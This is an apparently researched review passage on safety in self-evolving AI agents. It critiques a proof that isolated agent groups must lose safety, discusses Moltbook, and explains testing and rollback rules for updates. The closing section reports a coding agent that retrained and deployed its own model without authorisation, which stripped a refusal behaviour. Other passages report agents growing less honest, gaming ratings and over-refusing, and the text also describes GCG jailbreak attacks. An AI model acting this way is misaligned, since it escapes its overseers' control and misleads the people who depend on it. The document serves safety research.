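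The memory warning reduced successful attacks from 20.6% to 13.1% and left the agent's success on programming problems at 60%. In simulated sales, service, medical and financial cases, where agents copied actions that had earned good ratings, the warning lowered the average rate of unsafe decisions from 71.8% to 51.4%. Without any memory, the same models made no unsafe decisions in these cases.

Das and colleagues report that monitoring the evolving assistants' written reasoning for warning signs can reduce unsafe behaviour with few false alarms, but they tested this only on assistants whose weights did not change. Training the weights could also change how a model writes its reasoning, so the monitor would need new tests after each round of training.

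These repairs all leave the training reward unchanged, which is a serious limitation when the reward favours deception. Miceli-Barone and colleagues penalised their agents for moving away from the starting model, but the agents still became less honest. They cite a 2022 experiment by Liao and colleagues that added a detector for false statements to a bargaining agent's training and reduced its reward for lying. El and Zou also suggest checking for harmful behaviour during training, but warn that no single check will detect every kind. An agent could also learn to deceive in ways that the detector misses, just as attackers and defenders can learn to exploit a safety judge.

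## Whether an isolated group of agents must lose its safety training

Shao and colleagues measured lost refusals in particular systems. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much broader claim that no group of agents can keep evolving, stay completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged at the same time. They call this the "self-evolution trilemma". In their view, a group can stay safe only if it stops changing or accepts correction from outside. If they are right, improving the reward or the algorithm could not solve the problem as long as everything in the loop came from the agents themselves.

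### The premises

Let $\pi^*(z)$ be the probability that an ideally safe agent would produce the output $z$. Nobody can write this distribution down, but we only have to assume that it exists and puts nearly all its probability on a set of safe outputs. Let $\Theta_t$ be the weights of all the agents in round $t$.

Each round has two steps. First, the agents generate $N$ outputs, drawn independently from a mixture $P_t$ of their policies. They may filter these outputs, but only by using what is already in $\Theta_t$. Each agent then changes its weights to make the $N$ outputs as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum-likelihood fitting:

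$$\theta_{t+1} \in \arg\min_\theta \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta(z_i).$$

Isolation means that the safety target shaped only the starting weights, and that each later set of weights depends on nothing but the set before it and chance:

$$\pi^* \to \Theta_0 \to \Theta_1 \to \Theta_2 \to \cdots$$

The starting weights therefore contain all the information about human standards that the agents will ever have. Wang and colleagues measure the loss of safety by the KL divergence of $P_t$ from $\pi^*$, which is large when the agents rarely produce outputs that the ideal agent would often produce.

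### What a finite sample leaves out

Suppose a safe way of handling an unusual request makes up 1 in 1,000 of the agents' outputs. The chance that 1,000 independent samples contain no example of it is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

With 5,000 samples the chance is below 1%, so the problem mainly concerns behaviours with a probability of about $1/N$ or less.

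Agents don't necessarily forget a safety behaviour when a round of training includes no examples of it, even though nothing in that round directly reinforces it. Training starts from the current weights and usually changes them only a little. The same weights also produce related behaviour, so examples of refusing to write ransomware can help preserve refusals to write viruses. Probabilities must sum to one only across the responses to a single prompt, so making a correct answer to a mathematics question more likely doesn't by itself make the agent less likely to refuse a harmful request.

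Wang and colleagues allow for related examples by considering rounds in which the sample contains neither the behaviour nor anything similar to it. They then largely assume the decline they set out to prove, because they take the behaviour's expected probability to fall by a fixed fraction in such a round, apart from a remainder whose size they do not specify.

The assumption also covers only the rounds in which the behaviour is missing from the sample. The simplest learner copies the frequencies in its sample exactly. For this learner, the probability of the rare behaviour falls from 0.001 to zero in 37% of rounds. In the other 63%, the sample contains an average of 1.58 examples, so the probability rises to an average of 0.00158. The average across all rounds is 0.63 × 0.00158, or about 0.001, the same as the starting probability.

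Rare behaviours can still die out under this rule, because a behaviour whose frequency reaches zero never comes back. After enough rounds a single output remains, much as chance can leave a small, isolated population with one variant of a gene. But chance doesn't favour unsafe outputs. If 99% of the outputs are safe at the start, the last one remaining has a 99% chance of being safe. Sampling alone therefore threatens variety more than safety. A systematic loss of safety needs some other pressure, such as a reward for attempting every task.

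The KL measure doesn't distinguish a loss of safety from a loss of variety. A group that answers every harmful request with the same curt refusal has a large divergence because it has lost most of the ideal agent's variety, even though its replies are harmless.

### Information that cannot grow

The proof's other main step concerns mutual information, written $I(\pi^*; \Theta_t)$, which measures how much the weights reveal about the safety target. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, implies that an isolated system cannot gain such information:

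$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t).$$

The two sides of the inequality can be equal, yet Wang and colleagues conclude that the information "inevitably" decays. A counterexample is a group that keeps a frozen copy of its starting weights as part of its state. Even if the other agents keep changing and nothing enters from outside, the copy retains all the information about the target that the group started with. The premises allow the agents to filter their own outputs, and the frozen copy could serve as the filter.

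The inequality is also trivial unless the target is treated as random. The paper defines $\pi^*$ as one fixed distribution, so there is no uncertainty for the weights to reduce, and the mutual information is zero in every round. If the target were instead drawn from many possible human standards, the mutual information would measure how well the weights identify the right standard, not whether the agent follows it. For example, if two codes of conduct are equally likely to be correct, an agent that always follows the wrong one carries one bit of information about which is correct, the same as an agent that always follows the right one.

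The later steps of the paper do not close these gaps. In the final theorem, a safe behaviour faces "systematic decay pressure" once its probability has already fallen to about $1/N$. The theorem doesn't explain how a common behaviour, such as refusing most harmful requests, would become that rare. The corollary applies only once training has begun to concentrate on fewer outputs, and its conclusion that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades safety is far weaker than the impossibility claimed in the abstract.

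Wang and colleagues draw an analogy with thermodynamics, in which safety is a low-entropy state that decays in a closed system, as physical order does. But some of the failures they describe, such as an agent repeating one stock reply, have lower entropy than normal conversation, so entropy alone can't distinguish safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang and colleagues' September 2026 paper on why self-training levels off, states the inequality more carefully. It treats the weights and the target as random variables and concludes that a closed loop can "only preserve or reduce" information. This is correct, and it leaves open whether any safety is lost.

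### Rewards instead of likelihood

Most co-evolving systems train on rewards, often with a reference-model penalty, instead of fitting everything they sample. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, analysed this kind of training for single models. If training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the new probability of a line of reasoning $r$ is

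$$p^*(r) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(r)\, e^{g(r)/\beta},$$

where $g(r)$ is its chance of success and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If safety and success are statistically independent, favouring the successful lines of reasoning leaves the average level of safety where it was. Under these assumptions, a model could improve with no new information about safety and lose none of it.

Independence is a strong assumption. It fails if the habits that earn reward on ordinary tasks, such as never declining, also produce harmful replies. Cho and colleagues derive a limit on how much safety can change in such cases, but it is very loose. With $\beta$ at 0.001 or less, as in their experiments, the best policy would drop almost every line of reasoning that fails, so the limit is informative only if the starting model already succeeded more than half the time.

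On average across five sets of harmful requests, six models trained with rewards for correct mathematics or code gave harmful replies 3.2 percentage points less often than before that training. Two models trained to imitate worked solutions gave them 24.75 points more often.

The fall in the first average comes from mathematics models that began with little safety to lose, and gave harmful replies to 63% of the 1,000 requests in the largest set. The three reward-trained models that started as chat models all became somewhat less safe on that set. The rate of harmful replies rose from 14.3% to 14.9% in one version of a 7-billion-parameter model and to 17.1% in another, and from 9.9% to 15.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model. The two models that learned by imitation started from the same 32-billion-parameter model and reached 27.5% and 50.3%.

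Reward training therefore seems to erode safety much less than imitation does, which fits the control Shao and colleagues ran on Absolute Zero's solutions. The trilemma's premises describe imitation, so even a sound proof would not automatically extend to systems trained on rewards.

### Moltbook

Wang and colleagues first draw evidence from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026), agents post, comment and vote on the site while the people who set them up watch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, an analysis first released that February, covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Meta bought the site in March, and Reuters' *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026) reported that its founders would join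 the company's AI research division.

Wang and colleagues treat Moltbook as a closed society and describe six cases of decline. In one, an agent founded "Crustafarianism", a mock religion about crustaceans, and others announced they had joined and wrote doctrine for it. In another, the account WinWard urged machines to break free of human control and received only praise. Agents added details to a plan for destroying civilisation, and one responded to a call to overthrow humanity by repeatedly giving the same compliment about software design. Others took up a proposal for a compact symbolic language.

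Wang and colleagues classify the sixth case as a "collusion attack", which is odd because the replies included sensible advice. An agent posted what looked like a secret access key, and the agents who replied joked about it but also warned others not to use the key and recommended replacing it.

None of these cases tests the theory, which is about weights that change through training. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent every few hours to read the site, decide whether to post and go dormant again. This cycle has no training step. The posts an agent reads and its personality file, SOUL.md, can change its replies, but its weights stay the same.

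The site was also not isolated from people. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that about 17,000 human accounts controlled its claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Agents on a fixed schedule should post at regular intervals, so Li used irregular timing as a sign of human prompting. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

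The first Crustafarian post came from an account that posted irregularly. Four accounts, including WinWard, wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all on a single day. Li attributes these accounts to a human-run bot farm. Posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43% of all posts to 0.06% after a 44-hour shutdown that forced people to log their agents in again.

Timing is an imperfect sign of human control, since an agent could post irregularly for technical reasons. Li also interprets the shutdown inconsistently, saying in one place that human-run agents returned first and in another that scheduled agents did. The percentages are therefore rough, but other work supports the general conclusion. *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that one agent produced most of the Crustafarian traffic, although some activity continued after that agent stopped. It judged that probably no self-spreading idea had succeeded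 on the site.

The agents' behaviour was not uniformly bad either. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites an earlier study by Manik and Wang of 39,026 Moltbook posts. About 18% of the posts encouraged some action, but toxic replies were rare, which Manik and Wang took as a sign that the agents regulated one another. A few striking threads cannot show whether bad behaviour or mutual regulation was more typical, or whether behaviour got worse over time.

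### The two closed systems

The experiments in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* are more relevant. Wang and colleagues built two systems from Qwen3-8B and ran each for 20 rounds. The first followed Dr. Zero, with a proposer and a solver trained on rewards. In the second, agents discussed topics and stored summaries of the discussions in memory.

After each round, the researchers attacked the agents with GCG, a method that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. They used 50 requests and rated the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). In the reward-trained system, the average rating rose from 3.6 to 4.1 and a larger share of attacks succeeded. The system's accuracy also fell on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test for common misconceptions. In the memory-based system, resistance to attacks declined more slowly but truthfulness fell faster.

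These results show that safety can decline in such systems, which is consistent with the earlier measurements of misevolution, but they don't show that isolation caused the decline. The paper compares the two systems with each other but not with a version that received outside correction. Dr. Zero normally draws its questions from documents found with a search engine, so if the researchers kept that feature, the system wasn't fully isolated. Neither system follows the likelihood-fitting model in the proof, because Dr. Zero learns from rewards and the second system learns through stored text. The agents were also already giving quite harmful replies under attack at the start, scoring 3.6 out of 5, so this is a poor test of what happens to well-established safety behaviour.

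### Open questions and remedies

Later papers treat the matter as unresolved. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) notes that most mathematical guarantees about learning assume tasks and evaluators that don't depend on the learner. When agents generate these themselves, the guarantees no longer apply, but the guaranteed results may still hold, and a loop can still stabilize if each update changes the data only slightly. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists as an open problem which safety properties could survive a long series of different updates. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (November 2026) also treats as open whether a loop can preserve safety with no human input to its goals, feedback, updates or actions.

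Wang and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy but do not test them. The first is an outside verifier that removes unsafe or false outputs before the agents train on them. The verifier could be a set of fixed rules, which takes few resources to run but misses new problems, or people who review a sample of the outputs.

The second approach is to compare the agents with the original model at regular intervals and return to an earlier version if they have drifted too far. This needs no new information about human values, because it relies on what the original model has already learned about them. If it works, an isolated group can limit its loss of safety, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of impossibility. The comparison has to be with the original model, though, whereas the September paper's KL penalty compares the agents with the model at the start of the latest round.

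The third remedy is to increase variety by adding outside data or by sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common. Suppose an agent behaves one way 99.9% of the time and another way 0.1% of the time. Doubling the temperature, if it acted on whole behaviours, would raise the rarer one to about 3%. This would keep a rare safe behaviour from disappearing, but it would also make a rare harmful one 30 times as common.

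The last is deliberate forgetting, either by shrinking the weights slightly or by deleting old or unsafe memories. It makes sense to delete memories that a reliable check has identified as unsafe, but shrinking all the weights could weaken the original safety training along with everything else.

The trilemma still supports a weaker claim, that safety is not preserved automatically. If a loop's reward does not measure safety, nothing in the loop detects or reverses its loss. An outside signal can help, even without a person watching every round. In the attacker–defender contests, the judges were trained beforehand and stayed fixed, and the defenders still became much harder to attack. The signal has to cover harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* reports that giving agents experience of refusing reduced their unsafe behaviour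 but also led them to refuse too much.

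## Testing successive versions of agents that keep changing

Comparing agents with their original model, as Wang and colleagues propose, helps only if the tests can distinguish a worse version from a better one. Developers can test a model with fixed weights once before release, because users get the same model that was tested. In a co-evolving system, the next update makes the result out of date. Even an agent whose own weights stay fixed can behave differently once its partner learns a new tactic or its proposer switches to another kind of problem.

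The training reward cannot replace testing. In a zero-sum design such as CoMAS, the average reward stays at 0.5 whether the agents improve or get worse. SPIRAL's model won about half its games against its own recent versions while it was improving, but it would have won about as many if it had stopped learning.

### Cross-play

A cross-play test pairs agents that did not train together. Suppose an agent and its partner both learn a two-player game without draws, and the developers save both after each of three training rounds. The table gives invented win rates for the agent over 400 games in each pairing.

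| Agent | Partner from the same round | Partner from round 1 | Unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| Round 2 | 52% | 66% | 49% |
| Round 3 | 56% | 38% | 44% |

The third-round agent beats its current partner but loses 62% of its games against the first-round partner, which the second-round agent usually beat. The first column alone would suggest slow, steady progress. With 400 games, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so the losses are unlikely to be luck. The agent has probably learned to counter its partner's latest habits and forgotten how to handle the old ones. The second-round agent also does best against the unfamiliar partner, so it may be the better one to release.

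Zong and colleagues describe how AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, kept past versions in its pool of training opponents to prevent this kind of forgetting. It also trained "exploiters" to find the main agents' weaknesses. A developer who trains this way needs to keep some past versions out of training and use them for testing, since results against the versions used in training partly reflect practice.

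Cooperating agents need cross-play too, because they can develop habits that only their usual partner understands. The co-trained pair in *Stronger-MAS* almost always failed when the agents swapped roles. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) notes that traditional reinforcement-learning agents do much worse at Hanabi with unfamiliar partners. In its own tests of general-purpose language models, teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between.

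*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports cross-play in eleven environments and separates three cases: a policy paired with itself, with another policy from the same model, and with one from a different model. If the score already drops between two different policies from the same model, they probably relied on conventions specific to one run.

A cross-play result can also be distorted when the set of problems changes. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained a searcher that finds documents and a generator that answers from them, then combined versions from different stages of training. They counted only questions for which the searcher had found the right evidence, so the set of questions depended on the searcher. With the generator held fixed, later searchers led to a lower share of correct answers,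 which made the searchers appear to have got worse.

The later searchers were finding evidence for harder questions. Suppose an early searcher succeeds on 50 easy questions and the generator answers 45 of them correctly, or 90%. A later searcher succeeds on the same 50 and on 30 harder ones, and the generator correctly answers 45 of the easy questions and 18 of the harder ones, or 79% overall. When Park and colleagues compared the searchers only on questions where all of them had succeeded, the later searchers did at least as well as the earlier ones.

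### Replacing one part with its old version

Cross-play can reveal that a system has changed, and an ablation that swaps one role's version at a time can help find the cause. Suppose a team of a planner and a worker refuses 95% of harmful requests before an update and 88% after it. The team refuses 94% with the old planner and the new worker, but 89% with the new planner and the old worker, so most of the loss comes from the planner. The test also works when both roles share weights, because developers can load the old weights for only one role. Mismatched versions may cooperate badly, though, so a poor score from a mixed team doesn't always mean that the old version was worse.

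Park and colleagues used the same idea to compare their system with Search-R1, a single agent that both searches and answers. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 averaged 39.6% on seven benchmarks and their system averaged 42.3%. Their generator scored 41.0% when it was given the documents Search-R1 retrieved, so about half of the 2.7-point gain came from better answering and the rest from better searching.

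Developers can also test an agent with one component removed. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) froze copies of agents that learn written trading skills and tested them on new market episodes with and without those skills. Agents trained with one method, SkillBoost, scored 1.24 benchmark points lower without their skills. Those trained with another, SkillOpt, had outscored a non-learning agent by 0.76 points on familiar kinds of episode, but removing their skills hardly changed their score across all the new episodes.

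### Tasks and judges outside the training loop

All these comparisons need a judge that the agents haven't learned to satisfy. The audit of Dr. Zero met this condition because its verdicts never affected training. The judge used to train MAGIC's defender, by contrast, rated it much safer than GPT-4o did.

A larger test does not correct a biased judge. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, simulated harmful updates that lowered the true score by 10 points and a judge that overrated them by 25, so they looked like 15-point improvements. Developers in the simulation accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten proposed updates, whether they used 5,000 test items or 80,000. They accepted none when they also used a trusted procedure to measure the judge's error on a separate sample and allowed for it. However,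 with 5,000 items, they then accepted only 66% of the good updates, down from 100%. Lonkar has not tested the method on a real agent.

Test questions also become less reliable measures when developers use them repeatedly to choose between versions. If ten versions would each get 50% of all possible questions right, the best score among them on a 100-question test will be about 58% by chance alone. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) measured this effect with Qwen3-4B rewriting its own prompt. Using the same ten questions per category to choose which of 100 successive rewrites to keep overstated the final gain by 4.6 points, or by 6.8 points if the model also saw those questions. With 40 questions per category, the overstatement was about one point and could have been due to chance.

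### How many prompts a safety test needs

Suppose an update lowers an agent's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 92%. If the developers test each version on its own 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{200} + \frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{200}} \approx 0.025,$$

or 2.5 points. A test that wrongly reports a fall 5% of the time needs a measured fall of about 4 points, so it would detect the real 3-point fall only about a third of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, each version needs

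$$n = (1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times \frac{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.92 \times 0.08}{0.03^2} \approx 830$$

prompts. The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The required number grows quickly as the fall gets smaller, and detecting a drop from 95% to 94% takes about 6,400 prompts per version.

Giving both versions the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed. If the new version answers prompts that the old one refused in 4% of all cases, and the reverse happens in 1%, the net loss is still 3 points, but about 340 prompts are enough to detect it. HarmBench's 400 requests would then suffice, though they would be far too few for two unpaired samples.

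Testing after every update further increases the number of prompts needed. Over 20 harmless updates, a test with a 5% error rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, since $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. Lowering each test's error rate to 0.25% reduces the overall risk to about 5%, but each version then needs about 1,800 unpaired prompts.

Finding no significant fall is also weak evidence that an update is safe, because a small test misses most small losses. A stricter rule requires evidence that any loss is below a set tolerance. Testing many updates this way creates the opposite risk, that a harmful update eventually passes by luck. Lonkar limits this risk by giving each new update a smaller share of a fixed error allowance, so the shares never exceed the total, however many updates follow. With a 5% allowance, the first update gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the twentieth 0.0076%.

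This guarantee requires very large tests. Suppose the first update leaves refusals unchanged, the tolerance is 3 points, and the developers run one capability test and one safety test. By Lonkar's formulas, the update would be almost certain to pass the safety test with about 170,000 test prompts and 690,000 prompts for checking the judge. The formulas use worst-case assumptions about how scores vary, so ordinary tests can be much smaller, but they don't provide the same guarantee.

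### Keeping an update or going back

The basic acceptance rule is to keep an update only if capability rises and fixed safety and reliability tests do not fall, and otherwise to return to the last accepted version. Hamm and Zhang write it as two conditions:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{new}} - \bar{s}_{\text{current}} \ge \tau \quad \text{and} \quad s_{c,\text{new}} \ge a_c - \eta \ \text{ for every category } c.$$

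Here $\bar{s}$ is the average score, $s_c$ is the score in category $c$, such as refusals, $\tau$ is the smallest gain that counts, $\eta$ is the tolerated loss, and $a_c$ is the reference level for that category.

The choice of $a_c$ matters most over a long run. Suppose an agent starts with a refusal rate of 95%, the tolerance is 2 points, and each update lowers the rate by 1.5 points. If the developers compare each version with the previous one, ten updates all pass and the rate falls to 80%. If they compare each version with the starting level, they accept the first update, at 93.5%, and reject the second, at 92%. They could also compare with the best level reached so far, which protects later improvements as well.

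Hamm and Zhang tested these rules with Qwen3-4B rewriting a prompt for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry task. In 13 of the 30 runs with rules based only on the average score, at least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting level at some stage. In one run, the average rose from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. No final prompt had a loss that large, so testing only at the end would have missed all of these drops. No category fell that far in the 30 runs with rules that compared each category's score with its starting or best level. The average gain was 37 points when the comparison was with the starting level and 34 when it was with the best level, compared with 44 for the rule that kept any prompt with a higher average.

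Comparing each category with the previous version also prevented such losses, but those runs accepted only about four updates each, too few for small losses to add up. In longer simulations where improving one skill often harmed another, the previous-version rule lost a category in 20–58% of runs, compared with under 1% for the rules based on the starting or best level.

Other systems check individual tasks, because an average can hide new failures. *GRASP* (2026) accepts a change only if the gain in fixed tasks exceeds any increase in broken ones and the number of broken tasks is no higher than in the baseline. *SAGE* (2026) also requires wins to outnumber losses by more than chance would explain. On the OfficeQA benchmark with DeepSeek-V4, this cut the regression rate from 42.8% to zero. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) runs each proposed update and an alternative that the existing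 checker cannot tell apart from it, then compares their behavior. The share of runs that got worse at some point during ten self-updates fell from 30.39% to 0.43%.

In *EvoMoSkill* (2026), removing the limit on regressions lowered test scores in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 6.4 points. But removing another check, on held-out tasks, raised the score on SearchQA with Claude Opus 4.6 from 88.1% to 91.1%.

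Lin and colleagues' safeguards halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. With or without the safeguards, the tests used for selection agreed with results on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. The safeguards therefore helped mainly by rejecting more updates, not by identifying good ones more accurately.

These systems changed prompts, memories or written skills, which are easy to produce and replace. A rejected weight update can waste a whole training run. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes limiting this waste by stopping a run after several declines in a row and keeping its best saved version. In a co-evolving system, developers should restore the partners and the problem pool along with the agent. Otherwise, a restored solver may face a proposer that has adapted to the rejected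 version.

Some problems appear only once an agent is in use. Lonkar recommends a trial with limited traffic and permissions before full release, and notes that restoring an old version cannot undo actions such as a payment. *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (2025) tries edits to an agent's instructions, stored user preferences and tools, and keeps each one only if user ratings rise significantly. After two failures in a row, it returns to the last good state. However, ratings are a poor safety test. The customer service agent that Shao and colleagues studied had learned to grant refunds because refunds earned high ratings.

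### An agent that retrained its own model

An acceptance rule protects a system only if every update must pass through it. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent bypassed any such step. The same model powered the agent and an application that translated plain requests into "kelp", an invented query language. The application scored 0% on test queries. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training.

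The agent identified the shared model as the cause, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. This changed both the application and future instances of the agent. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and the model's weights, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, although they completed the whole process less reliably.

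The experiment gave the agent everything it needed, including the means to deploy a new model, and a model that lacks knowledge of kelp is a natural candidate for training. The result therefore shows that an agent can take this step without being asked, but not how often agents do so in ordinary workplaces. In Irregular's tests, the retraining also removed a refusal behaviour that the model had learned, and an updated model could reproduce sensitive information without access to the original source. Such an update would have passed a test on kelp queries. A fixed refusal test could have detected the lost refusals, but detecting the leaked information would have required a test designed for that purpose.

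Nobody had separately authorised the agent to train the model or deploy the result. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also distinguishes evidence that an update is useful from permission to use it more widely. *ETA* (2026), a framework for agents that act in physical or simulated environments, enforces this distinction in software. The model may propose an update, but only a separate program can put it into use, after held-out tests show a gain and no loss of safety. For weight updates, the equivalent would be to let the agent save a new version without giving it the credentials to replace the deployed one.
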